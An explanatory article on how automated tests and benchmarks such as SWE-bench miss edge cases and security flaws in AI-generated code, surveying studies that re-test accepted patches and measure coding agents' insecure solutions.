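# Expert review of AI-generated code: finding the edge cases and security flaws that automated tests miss

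## What do automated tests check in generated code, and what can an expert add?

In expert review of AI-generated code, people with relevant skill examine programs that a language model wrote. A code-generating model is a language model that writes code from a request in words. A coding agent is such a model that can also read a codebase (all the source files of a program), run commands and revise its own work. Developers and researchers mostly judge the output of both by running it on chosen inputs. They accept the code if it does what it should.

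Automated tests take little effort to run and repeat, and they catch many mistakes, but some defects get through. Expert review is largely a search for these. Code can fail on an edge case, an unusual but permitted input or state such as an empty list, a zero or two simultaneous requests. It can also contain a vulnerability, a defect that lets someone break one of the system's security rules, for instance by reading another customer's files.

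### How tests grade a patch

Most requests to a coding agent concern an existing program. The agent responds with a patch, a set of changes to the codebase, which is submitted in a pull request for review before it is merged. The best-documented scheme for grading patches comes from SWE-bench, which Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023 as a set of tasks for comparing models.

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes how the benchmark's tasks are made. Each task starts with an "issue", a written report of a problem with a popular open-source project. A developer wrote a fix, along with new or changed tests, and a maintainer (a person responsible for the project who decides which changes to merge) accepted it. The model receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it was before the fix, but it doesn't see the developer's fix, known as the gold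 patch, or the tests.

Two groups of tests determine the grade. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old codebase and should pass once the problem is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests already pass and must still pass after the repair, to check that it hasn't broken anything else. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) explains that the benchmark's builders confirm this behavior by running the tests before and after applying the gold patch. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) says that a partial repair counts as a failure, just as having no usable patch does.

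The scheme is still used even though particular benchmarks have lost trust. OpenAI helped produce SWE-bench Verified, a screened set of 500 tasks, but later stopped reporting scores on it, partly because of faulty tests (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). SWE-Bench Pro, the successor OpenAI recommended at the time, grades patches in the same way. Software teams do something similar in daily work, where an automated system can rerun the tests after every change.

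### What the tools measure

A test suite is a set of programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare its behavior with what the test writers expect. A functional test checks that a feature works as requested. A security test checks that a specific misuse fails, so someone must think of that misuse beforehand.

Each test needs a test oracle, a rule for deciding whether the observed behaviour is right. For an adding function, the oracle might be "2 + 2 gives 4". In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of telling desired from incorrect behaviour for a given input the "test oracle problem". Oracles are also incomplete. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner gives an example from fellow tester Doug Hoffman, in which a program that takes ten hours to answer 4 satisfies the oracle but is clearly broken.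 A tester could add a time limit, but the program might also leak memory, delete a file or send something to the printer, and nobody can list everything that should not happen.

Code coverage is the share of the code that runs at least once during the tests. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), published by the US standards institute NIST, recommends at least 80%. Coverage is useful for finding lines that the tests never run, but it is weaker evidence that the other lines are correct, because a line can run a thousand times without receiving the input that makes it fail.

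Static analysis automatically searches source code for suspect patterns without running the code, and a code scanner is a tool that does this for security. The simplest scanners look for any use of an outdated function, while the most elaborate can verify that code follows a communication protocol. Scanners often label their findings with a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness.

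Route Fifty's *NIST outlines standards for critical software use and verification* (2021) summarizes NIST's advice and describes fuzzing as running a program on a huge number of inputs with little human supervision. Because a machine generates the inputs, nobody has written down the correct output for each one, so a fuzzer usually watches for obvious failures such as crashes and hangs.

Even a large number of passing tests cannot settle whether code is correct, partly because there can be too many possible inputs to try. A function that takes two 64-bit whole numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of inputs, roughly 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years. Also, if a finite list of tests leaves out any inputs, one can write a program that passes every test by looking up the expected answer for each input on the list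 and returning nonsense for everything else. Ordinary code seldom behaves this way, but a pass is direct evidence only about the inputs tested, and anything about the others is inference. That inference is fairly safe where the untested inputs go through the code in the same way as the tested ones, but poor where some of them behave in a way that no one considered.

### A function that guards a directory

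A short example shows how this happens in practice. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, asked people to write a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, with the restriction that files outside the directory "/safedir" must stay out of reach. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, reprint the task beside an insecure answer from ChatGPT. A minimal function with the same flaw looks like this:

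```python
import os

def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError(path)
    return open(full)
```

`abspath` turns the path into an absolute one, which starts at the top of the file system. It also resolves any ".." steps, which mean "go up one directory". The function then compares the first eight characters with "/safedir" and rejects the path if they differ.

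| Path requested | What the function does | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| /safedir/report.txt | opens the file | yes |
| /etc/passwd | refuses | yes |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | works out /etc/passwd, refuses | yes |
| /safedir_private/key | opens the file | no |
| /safedir/latest, a symbolic link to /etc/passwd | opens /etc/passwd | no |

The first two rows, one permitted path and one forbidden path, would make a reasonable small test suite. Together they run every line of the function and both outcomes of the `if`, so coverage is 100%. The function is still wrong, because it compares characters, while a file system works with whole directory names. "/safedir_private/key" begins with the same eight characters as "/safedir" but is in a directory next to the protected one.

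The last row fails for another reason. `abspath` works on the text of the path and does not follow symbolic links, which are directory entries that point to other locations. Opening a link opens whatever it points to, so someone who can place a link inside /safedir can use it to read any file the program has permission to read.

The other tools might not help much. A fuzzer that watches for crashes would report nothing, since both forbidden files open without an error. A code scanner may flag a function that opens a user-supplied path, but its rules determine whether it treats the prefix check as a sufficient guard.

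A repair can easily fix only one of the two flaws. An AI reviewer that McAleese and colleagues tested on the ChatGPT answer identified both and suggested `os.path.commonpath`, which compares paths directory by directory, "or a more robust method". Using `commonpath` fixes the flaw involving the neighbouring directory but not the one involving links, because it too works on text. The function has to resolve the links first (with `os.path.realpath`, for example). Even then, an attacker might swap a file for a link after the function checks the path and before it opens the file.

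In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, two researchers graded each answer separately for correctness and security. An answer was correct if it opened files inside /safedir. Access to an AI assistant made no difference to correctness on this task. Four of the 33 people with the assistant (12%) and four of the 14 without it (29%) gave secure answers, but the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups after controlling for background. Most participants were students and the assistant was a 2022 model, so these percentages are weak evidence about programmers or models today. The type of mistake is more instructive, because the assistant's code often checked whether the path started with "/safedir" but usually failed to resolve the path first. The researchers' rubric also has a gap, since its definitions of partly secure and insecure answers cover ".." and symbolic links but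 don't mention neighbouring directories with similar names.

The same flaw has turned up in released software. Anthropic publishes a program that gives a language model access to chosen directories on a user's computer. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* describes how a security researcher read the program's public source code and noticed a `startsWith` comparison. Because of this comparison, a user who allowed access to /mnt/finance/data also allowed access to /mnt/finance/data-archived. The researcher told Anthropic in June 2025, after another researcher, Elad Beber, had already reported the problem, and a later release fixed it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, classifies the flaw as path traversal (CWE-22) and rates its severity as high. The security firm Intruder lists a related flaw in the same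 program, involving symbolic links, as CWE-59. It is unclear whether a person or a model wrote the faulty check.

### Misses and false alarms

Kaner distinguishes two ways an oracle can mislead: a miss, where the program passes although it did something wrong, and a false alarm, where it fails although it behaved properly.

The /safedir function is a miss. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) identifies a structural cause of misses on SWE-bench. Grading runs only the test files that the original developer changed, but a patch can affect parts of the program that those files don't test. In one case, from the algebra library SymPy, an agent's patch passed although it failed to raise an error that the developer's patch raised correctly. Researchers have since measured how often this happens. People who write their own tests have the same problem. One participant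 in the Perry experiment tested a C function that formats numbers with commas and was satisfied, although the function set aside too little memory for the text it produced.

Automated tests can fail code that solves the problem. In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the issue asks for diagrams that display type information. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem under any other name fails before any checks run. OpenAI gives this example and another in which the tests cover three reported problems but the model receives a description of only one.

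Black and colleagues say that running software on test cases has the advantage of producing few false alarms, if any. That seems right for a team that tests its own code against its own expectations, but it holds less well when tests written for one developer's solution are used to judge another's. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* makes this point about tests taken from pull requests, which developers wrote to validate a specific change and never meant as a neutral standard.

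A single score can hide both wrong code that passes the tests and correct code that fails them. Suppose a model writes 100 patches, 60 correct and 40 wrong, and the tests pass 57 of the correct ones and 8 of the wrong ones. The reported score is 65%, fairly close to the true 60%, but about one in eight passing patches is defective.

The usual measure for reviewers is the detection rate, or recall, which is the share of known defects that a method finds. If a program contains ten known defects and a reviewer reports eight problems, six of them real, the detection rate is 60% and there are two false alarms. Another reviewer might report thirty problems, finding nine of the ten defects and raising 21 false alarms. Who did better depends on how much work it takes to investigate a false alarm and how much harm a missed defect can do. The detection rate counts only defects that somebody planted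 or had already found, so it leaves out any that nobody knows about.

### Who the experts are

Barr and colleagues write that when no automated rule can determine whether a program behaves correctly, the final source of that information is a human, who may know informal specifications, norms and facts about the field. Reviewers vary a good deal in how much of this they know, and "expert" can refer to at least four sorts of people.

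Contractors paid to review code usually have no connection with the project. Those in the study by McAleese and colleagues reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each piece of code. They could run the code and consult manuals, but some did not know particular libraries well enough. A contractor can still compare the code with the request and notice that it solves a slightly different problem, which matters when the tests contain the same misreading.

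Professional developers know from experience how people use code after its release, even if they haven't worked on the particular software under review. For instance, they know that someone will eventually pass in an empty list. OpenAI had experienced developers like these screen tasks for SWE-bench Verified, with three of them judging each task independently.

The maintainer knows the project's intent and context, including why an odd-looking line exists, which other programs depend on the project, and what its users were promised. Much of this may not be written down. For the /safedir function, a maintainer could say whether the server has a directory called /safedir_private and who can create links.

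Security specialists study how attackers behave. In threat modelling, for example, they describe a system's likely attackers, with their goals and methods, and list the threats that follow. Black and colleagues add that this may identify small pieces of code, typically under 100 lines, that deserve a manual review with questions such as "does the software require authorization when it should?" The /safedir function is one such piece. A functional test checks that a user with a permitted path gets the file, while a specialist works out what someone who wants the key in /safedir_private would type. The result may be an exploit, which is an input or sequence of actions that demonstrates a vulnerability by using it. The researcher who read Anthropic's code had worked on file-system software at Microsoft early in his career and learned there how hard file-system security is to get right.

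One person can fill several of these roles, and a maintainer with a security background is very useful to a project. But a detection rate measured on one group of reviewers may not hold for another. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own comparison of contractors with AI reviewers, and they think it is surely possible to find people who would outperform the models.

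## Which edge cases do test suites miss?

A function can be far simpler than the one guarding /safedir and still pass its tests with a mistake inside. Suppose someone asks a code-generating model for a Python function that returns the last k items of a list, and gets this:

```python
def last_items(xs, k):
    return xs[-k:]
```

In Python, `xs[-k:]` means "start k places from the end and take everything from there". The tests call the function on the list [4, 5, 6, 7] with k = 1, 2 and 3. All three pass, and coverage is 100% because there is only one line to run.

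| k | Result | What the request implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [7] | [7] |
| 2 | [6, 7] | [6, 7] |
| 3 | [5, 6, 7] | [5, 6, 7] |
| 0 | [4, 5, 6, 7] | an empty list |
| 5 | [4, 5, 6, 7] | unclear: all four items, or an error |
| -1 | [5, 6, 7] | unclear, probably an error |

The function fails for zero because minus zero is zero, so Python starts at the beginning and takes the whole list. An email program that used this function to show unread messages would work until the user had read everything, then show the entire mailbox.

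Counting from the front, with `xs[len(xs) - k:]`, returns an empty list for k = 0 and passes tests with k = 0, 1, 2 and 3, but it can return too few items when k is larger than the list. For k = 5, the starting position is 4 − 5 = −1, which in Python means "one from the end", so the result is [7]. The original function returned all four items. If another part of the email program asks for the last 50 messages in a mailbox that holds 30, it now gets 20 instead of all 30.

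### Coverage gaps and semantic blind spots

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the weaknesses of SWE-bench's tests into two categories. A coverage gap is code that the patch affects but no test runs. A semantic blind spot is a place where the tests run the code but accept behaviour that is only superficially correct.

The mistake in `last_items` is a blind spot, and so is the one in their main example, which comes from the web framework Django. The issue was a request for Django to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The developer's test used a text password. Twenty-five accepted patches didn't convert the password to text, so they fail when someone has configured it as a whole number.

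In both cases, nobody tested the input that would have revealed the bug. Tests can also miss a bug because their oracle, the check on the output, is too loose. For example, a test might call `last_items` with k = 0 and check only that the result is a list. This test runs the faulty line on the input that triggers the bug, but it passes even though the returned list is wrong.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows how much untried inputs can matter. The researchers built a system called EvalPlus and applied it to HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. They showed ChatGPT each task's reference solution, a human-written answer that counts as correct, and asked for difficult inputs, about 30 per task. A program then altered these to make up to a thousand more, for instance by adding one to a number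 or repeating an item in a list. They used the reference solution's output as the expected answer for each input.

The enlarged benchmark has 764 tests per task. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the old tests beat it on the new ones.

One of the wrong answers was ChatGPT's function for returning a sorted list of the elements that two lists share. It sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a set, which in Python has no guaranteed order. The original tests missed the error because they used small numbers such as 2, 3 and 4, which usually come out of a set in order anyway. If both lists are [6, 8, 1], the function returns 8 first instead of 1.

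These models are long out of date, but another of the paper's results is still useful. Liu and colleagues looked for small sets of tests that could replace the full 764, and found that choosing tests by the mistakes models actually made worked better than choosing them by which lines of code they ran. About 11 tests per task preserved the full suite's coverage, but GPT-4 scored 86.0% on them, nearly as high as on the original tests. Its score fell to 78.7% on a set of about 14 per task, chosen because they had caught other models' wrong answers.

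The SWE-ABS method applies the same idea to whole projects. GPT-5 writes new tests from the issue, the gold patch and the developer's tests. A coverage tool then looks for patch-related lines that no test runs, and GPT-5 writes tests for those. Next, it writes deliberately wrong patches that pass the developer's tests. Three models vote on whether each of these behaves differently from the gold patch, and GPT-5 writes more tests to reject the wrong ones that still pass.

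Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the resulting tests on 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 top-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. Agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points, and one agent fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. The first batch of generated tests rejected accepted patches on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not run raised this to 198, and adding the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. Most of the improvement over the first batch therefore came from imagining how a plausible patch could be wrong.

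### When the grading program misreads a result

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and less aggressive system by the same first author, used GPT-4o to find where new tests belonged in a project's test files and to write them. The team ran the new tests on the gold patch and on each accepted patch, and two of the researchers, with four years' experience in software testing, reviewed the discrepancies.

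Researchers who added tests to SWE-bench found 36 tasks whose original tests were inadequate. On those tasks, 170 of 599 accepted patches in SWE-bench Lite (a 300-task subset) failed the added tests, as did 92 of 584 in SWE-bench Verified. In one task, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing data. The developer's test had values missing from both x and y. An agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately, so when only x had missing values, the lists ended up with different lengths and the function stopped with an error.

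Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found a grading error that no new test could fix. After a test run, SWE-bench's grading program searches the log for each test's name and result. If an entry ran over two lines, the program could read a line of description as the test's name. Correcting this changed the records for more than half the tasks in both subsets and exposed 64 wrongly accepted patches in Lite and 79 in Verified. Their total of 345 wrongly accepted patches appears to combine these with the ones the new tests caught.

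Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, describe an odder failure in an older collection of automatic repairs to the PHP interpreter, the program that runs code written in the PHP language. The test setup used the patched interpreter to help judge its own test results.

The additional tests and the corrected log reader changed the rank of about a quarter of the entries on the Verified leaderboard and 41% of those on Lite. The effect on scores seems to have been small. When Yu, Cao and colleagues applied UTBoost to their own 11,041 patches, it rejected 105 and lowered scores by 0.7 points on average. SWE-ABS rejected about twenty times as many of the same patches, so the number of wrong patches a study reports depends heavily on how thoroughly the patches are tested. It also depends on how often the new tests are themselves wrong.

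### Tests that share the author's misreading

Coding agents usually write their own tests as they work. An agent that overlooked k = 0 when writing `last_items` may well overlook it again when testing. Or it may run the function to get the expected answer, and write a test asserting the wrong answer, that k = 0 returns [4, 5, 6, 7]. Anyone who later fixes the function will then see that test fail.

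Wu and colleagues warn that a newly generated test can check more behaviour but still misread the issue in the same way as the broken patch. Hiding the test from the agent until the patch is finished prevents the agent from fitting the patch to the test, but it doesn't help if the same model wrote both and misunderstood the issue in the same way each time.

*SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the tests that agents write, using 619 tasks in ten programming languages and 82,579 patches from a wide range of models. The 27,749 patches that pass the official tests count as correct, and the 54,830 that fail count as wrong. Twelve combinations of model and agent each wrote a test suite for every task, and the researchers ran each suite on all of that task's patches.

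Lu and colleagues use "weak specification" for when tests don't sufficiently check the required behaviour and so let wrong patches through, and "solution bias" for when tests reject correct patches because of how they implement the fix. A test suite needs to avoid both, since one that rejected every patch would let no wrong patches through but would be useless.

Under the paper's strict main measure, a test suite succeeds on a task only if it reproduces the reported problem, accepts every correct patch and rejects every wrong one, with about 133 patches per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, succeeding on 9.2% of tasks (95% confidence interval roughly 7% to 11.5%), but its lead over two Claude models could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of the wrong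 patches and accepting 76.5% of the correct ones.

One test suite had both faults. Users of the web server Caddy could not list several addresses in a setting called `default_bind`. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tests that failed on the old code and passed on the developer's fix, which is the usual sign of a good test. However, the tests didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so they accepted a wrong patch. They also required an error when the setting was empty, so they rejected a correct one. The issue mentions neither point.

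This makes it hard to say how bad the 50.2% figure is. A patch counts as correct here if it passed the official tests, so a generated test is marked wrong when it catches a real defect that those tests miss. That could happen fairly often. Yu, Cao and colleagues also strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and the stronger tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch on 97 of them. More than half of the tasks in SWEPatchTest come from the same benchmark. Lu and colleagues screened out tasks with poor official tests, using a language model and then manual review, so the problem is probably smaller in their set. But some of the apparent solution bias may come from generated tests correctly rejecting faulty patches.

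The experiment also doesn't show whether, or by how much, a model's tests are more likely to miss errors in its own patches than in other models' patches, because it ran each suite on a mixture of patches from more than twenty models. Answering that would require comparing each suite's results on the two groups.

### Damage outside the tested files

The simplest way to strengthen SWE-bench is to run the existing test files it leaves out, the ones the original developer didn't change. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* did this for 877 accepted patches from three agents. Sixty-eight (7.8%) failed a test that the developer's own patch passed, not counting tests that only check coding style. The agents' scores fell by 3.8 to 5.2 points.

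The researchers then built a tool, PatchDiff, to look for damage that the developers' tests also miss. It gives GPT-4o mini the accepted patch, the gold patch and the code that calls the changed functions, and prompts the model to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff produced such tests for 29.6% of the accepted patches.

A difference is not necessarily a defect, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and four to be right. They couldn't judge the other 51 because the issues didn't include enough detail. Half of the 22 wrong patches made the requested change but broke something unrelated. From this sample and the failures they had already found, the researchers estimate that 11% of all accepted patches are wrong and that this inflates scores by a little over six points.

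In 21 of the 77 patches, the difference came from something the agent added that was not in the developer's patch, such as handling for an extra special case. In only four did it come from something the agent left out. Even an added safety check that seems careful can interfere with code that used to work.

### Comparing the experiments

| Study | Extra tests | Accepted code rejected | Effect on scores |
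|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (EvalPlus) | ChatGPT's inputs, multiplied by a program | reported as scores only | GPT-4 from 88.4% to 76.2% |
| *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* | all the developers' existing tests | 68 of 877 patches | down 3.8 to 5.2 points |
| The same study, with PatchDiff | GPT-4o mini, then manual inspection | about 11%, estimated from a sample | down about 6 points |
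| Yu, Zhu and colleagues (UTBoost) | GPT-4o, then manual review | 170 of 599 (Lite) and 92 of 584 (Verified), on affected tasks only | down 0.7 points in a later rerun |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues (SWE-ABS) | GPT-5, then manual correction | 2,184 of 11,041 patches | down 14.6 points on average |
| Lu and colleagues (SWEPatchTest) | twelve agent configurations | does not apply: it grades the tests | none |

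Averaging these figures would be a mistake. Wu and colleagues decline to combine such rates because each comes from a different sample of patches, checked in a different way. The UTBoost percentages, for example, exclude every task whose tests seemed adequate.

The SWE-ABS figure needs the most care because it is the largest and because the paper describes all 2,184 rejected patches as incorrect. A manual inspection found that the generated tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required incidental details of the gold patch, and people had to correct them. The paper calls this a 10.6% false-negative rate, but it is the share of tasks with faulty tests and doesn't measure how many correct patches the remaining tests reject. Excluding those 53 tasks gives more conservative figures of 1,683 rejected patches (15%) and an average score drop of 11.2 points.

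Models wrote all the patches in these experiments. In the PatchDiff and UTBoost studies, the researchers judged the disputed patches themselves, although they did not maintain the projects. The research organisation METR has since asked maintainers to review such patches, and they may well judge them differently.

### Types of missed case

None of these experiments counts missed cases by the kind of input or situation that reveals them. The SWE-ABS paper comes closest. Two of its researchers sorted 100 rejected patches by the mistake in the code: 47 had wrong logic, 35 were incomplete fixes, seven confused data types, six mishandled a boundary, one had an off-by-one error, and four had other mistakes. Plain boundary mistakes were rare, although many of the incomplete fixes also overlooked unusual conditions.

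Boundary values, such as k = 0, are the smallest, largest or empty inputs that a program permits. Sphinx, which generates documentation from source code, has to turn Python expressions back into text. An agent's patch correctly dropped the parentheses from expressions such as `A[(1, 2)]`, but it also dropped them from `A[()]`, producing `A[]`, which is not valid Python.

Malformed input, such as seaborn's half-missing data or a negative k, is incomplete or has the wrong form. The right response might be to repair, ignore or reject it, and a test can check for that response only after someone has chosen it.

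Test suites can miss bugs in error paths, the parts of a program that run when something goes wrong. In one patch for the algebra library SymPy, the agent wrote code to catch a `SympifyError` without defining or importing that name. Python looks up the name only when an error reaches that line. No test caused such an error, so the patch passed, but a user who hits one will get a second, more confusing error.

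Tests can miss concurrency errors, which occur when a program mishandles several things happening at once. For example, if two customers request the last seat on a flight and the program checks availability for both before recording either sale, it sells the seat twice. A test that makes one booking at a time cannot trigger this error. None of the cases described in these papers is of this type, but their methods are poorly suited to finding such errors, so the absence is weak evidence of how common they are. PatchDiff runs each candidate test 20 times with each patch, and a timing error that occurs once in a thousand runs has about a 2% chance of appearing in 20. SWEPatchTest gives no credit for a rejection if the result changes between runs. This rule is sensible because unreliable tests waste developers' time, but it excludes tests that catch a timing error only some of the time.

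Persistent state is data that outlasts the run that created it, such as files, database records and login sessions. One Django issue concerned writing session data in an older format so that older code could read it. An agent's patch passed the tests for the issue but failed another test of the existing function that reads the format, apparently because the writing and reading code did not match. Test systems usually start each run from a clean copy, which makes results repeatable but leaves out old data unless someone deliberately creates it.

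A patch can also break untouched code that interacts with it. In another SymPy issue, programmers who built their own variant of the `Permutation` class kept getting plain `Permutation` objects back. An agent fixed the main way of creating these objects but missed an internal helper that other operations use. The existing tests didn't catch the mistake because they created permutations in the ordinary ways. Running a project's whole test suite helps only if someone has already written a test for the affected part.

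### What a person still has to specify

Automated methods can find many of these cases cheaply. SWE-ABS cost about $2.50 and took 18.5 minutes per task, not counting the manual inspection. Agents can also learn to write better tests. Lu and colleagues trained a model on examples chosen for how well they distinguished correct patches from wrong ones, and its success rate on their main measure rose from 1.3% to 3.9%. That is still very low, though the measure is harsh. The same training made the model better at repairing code.

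The larger obstacle is that all four experiments that re-scored models had a correct solution to compare with. In ordinary work there isn't one, because the agent is being asked to write it. Yu, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't work when only a description of the problem exists.

Even a reference solution can be wrong. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's human-written references: ten had faulty logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One was a function for validating dates, which contained this condition:

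```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python groups the `and` before the `or`, so the function rejects the 31st of every month, including 31 December. The original tests missed this bug. The researchers had to rewrite all 164 reference solutions, and for 83 tasks they also specified the valid inputs so that the generator wouldn't test functions on inputs they weren't meant to handle.

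Someone also has to decide which differences matter. For an issue in the testing tool pytest, the gold patch shortened displayed values to 42 characters, a number that wasn't in the issue. The generated tests required exactly 42 and rejected other working fixes. A person can see that this detail is arbitrary, but in other cases reading the code isn't enough. One of the 51 undecided patches in the PatchDiff study concerned saving a figure to a file in the plotting library Matplotlib. The agent's patch lost the link between the figure and its drawing surface after reloading, while the developer's patch kept it available. The issue was only about the crash when saving, so a maintainer would have to judge whether users rely on that link.

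For `last_items`, a person could settle the matter with a short rule, where `result` is what the function returns:

```python
n = min(k, len(xs))
assert len(result) == n
assert xs[:len(xs) - n] + result == xs
```

The result must have `min(k, len(xs))` items, and putting the rest of the list back in front of it must give the original list. A program that tested this rule on random lists and small values of k would find the mistake at k = 0 almost immediately, and the mistake in the attempted repair soon afterwards. But using `min(k, len(xs))` means someone has already decided that asking for too many items should return all of them rather than raise an error. The rule doesn't cover negative k, so someone would have to decide about that too.

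## Which security flaws survive passing tests and code scanners?

Requests often leave out security rules, much as the request for `last_items` left out negative k, and code that breaks one can work perfectly for everyone who uses it as intended. Suppose a coding agent has to let customers of a web shop view their invoices, and writes this:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
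def show_invoice(invoice_id):
    invoice = Invoice.query.get_or_404(invoice_id)
    return render_template("invoice.html", invoice=invoice)
```

If an invoice page doesn't check that the invoice belongs to the signed-in customer, a customer viewing invoice 4031 can change the number in the address to 4032 and read someone else's invoice. The page would still pass a functional test that signs in as a customer, opens one of that customer's invoices and checks the amount. It would also pass a test that it blocks visitors who haven't signed in.

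A vulnerability is usually something the code allows but shouldn't, often because nobody wrote a check. Test coverage doesn't reveal a missing check because it only counts lines that exist. A short security test can catch a missing access check by signing in as one customer, requesting another's invoice and confirming that the request is refused.

### A benchmark built from old vulnerabilities

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents make such mistakes. "Vibe coding" means describing software in ordinary language and accepting the generated code with little review. The paper's benchmark, SusVibes, turns human developers' past mistakes into new feature requests.

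The researchers started with about 20,000 records of vulnerability fixes and kept those from Python projects where the developers had changed the tests along with the code. For each fix, they went back to the version just before it and had a coding agent delete the feature that contained the flaw. Another agent wrote a request describing what the missing feature should do, without mentioning security. The agent under evaluation has to rebuild the feature, given the request and the codebase.

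Two sets of human-written tests grade the result. The functional tests were in the project before the vulnerability was fixed, and the developers added the security tests with the fix. Each task has an average of 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests. To validate each task, the researchers ran the tests on three versions of the codebase. The version without the feature had to fail, the old flawed version had to pass the functional tests but fail the security tests, and the repaired version had to pass everything. So in every task, the functional tests had already missed a real vulnerability.

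Like the Pylint test for `get_annotation`, a security test taken from a developer's fix may reject a good solution because it differs from that fix. Five software engineering experts therefore examined the security tests for 200 tasks. They found that 49.5% of the tests would accept any secure solution, 44% checked the right property but might reject some unusual secure solutions, and 6.5% depended on the developer's own implementation. The experts rewrote tests where they could and cross-checked the results, which left 186 tasks covering 79 CWE types.

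SWE-agent, an open-source agent framework, solved the most tasks when paired with the model Claude 4 Sonnet. Of its 186 solutions, about 106 (57%) worked, and only 22 (11.8%) also passed the security tests. No other pairing of agent and model produced secure solutions for more than 12.9% of tasks.

These agents were already instructed to follow best security practices. Telling SWE-agent and Claude which CWE type to avoid raised the share of secure solutions only to 15.1%. In another variant, the agent first had to choose the relevant CWE types from a list. It picked about seven per task but often missed the right one. The share of secure solutions was 14.5%, and the share of working solutions fell to 50%.

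One of the insecure solutions returned the right answer every time. The task, from Django, was to write a function that compares a password with the stored hash, a scrambled form of the password. In outline, the agent's version began like this:

```python
if password is None or not is_password_usable(encoded):
    return False
```

Returning `False` is correct, but the function returns it too quickly. Password checks are deliberately slow, and Django's secure version runs a dummy check in these cases so that failed logins take about the same time. Without the dummy check, an attacker can time the replies to work out which usernames exist. An ordinary test checks only the returned value, not how long the function takes to return it.

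Each SusVibes task asks for a feature that a human developer once implemented with a security flaw, so the percentages don't describe generated code in general. They may also overstate how secure the agents' code is, because a solution counts as secure if it avoids the original flaw, even if it contains a new one that the tests don't cover.

### Scores for 2026 models

The security firm Endor Labs runs commercial coding agents on a 200-task version of SusVibes. It markets a security tool for such agents, so it benefits when they do badly. As of June 2026, Cursor with GPT-5.5 was the most secure pairing of coding tool and model on its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. Newer models have since overtaken it. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) gives results for two Anthropic models, and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) gives results for one from OpenAI.

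| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Share of working solutions that are insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, has improved a lot. But newer agents complete many more tasks, so the share of all requests that end in working but insecure code has hardly changed, at 47.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 49.8% for Fable 5.1. A team that merged everything that passed its functional tests would merge about as many vulnerabilities per hundred of these requests as before.

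*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) found a similar gap in a separate run of SusVibes. Every frontier model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests. This is a single-author preprint, but its agreement with Endor Labs' result makes it less likely that the company's commercial interest explains the gap.

The order at the top of the table is less certain. The original fixes are public, so a model may have memorized them in training. Endor Labs runs an automated search for suspicious solutions, uses a language model to judge them, and removes those judged to be memorized. If it kept them, Opus 5 would lead with 46.4%, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 41.3%. The firm's percentages also exclude tasks whose security tests are too strict.

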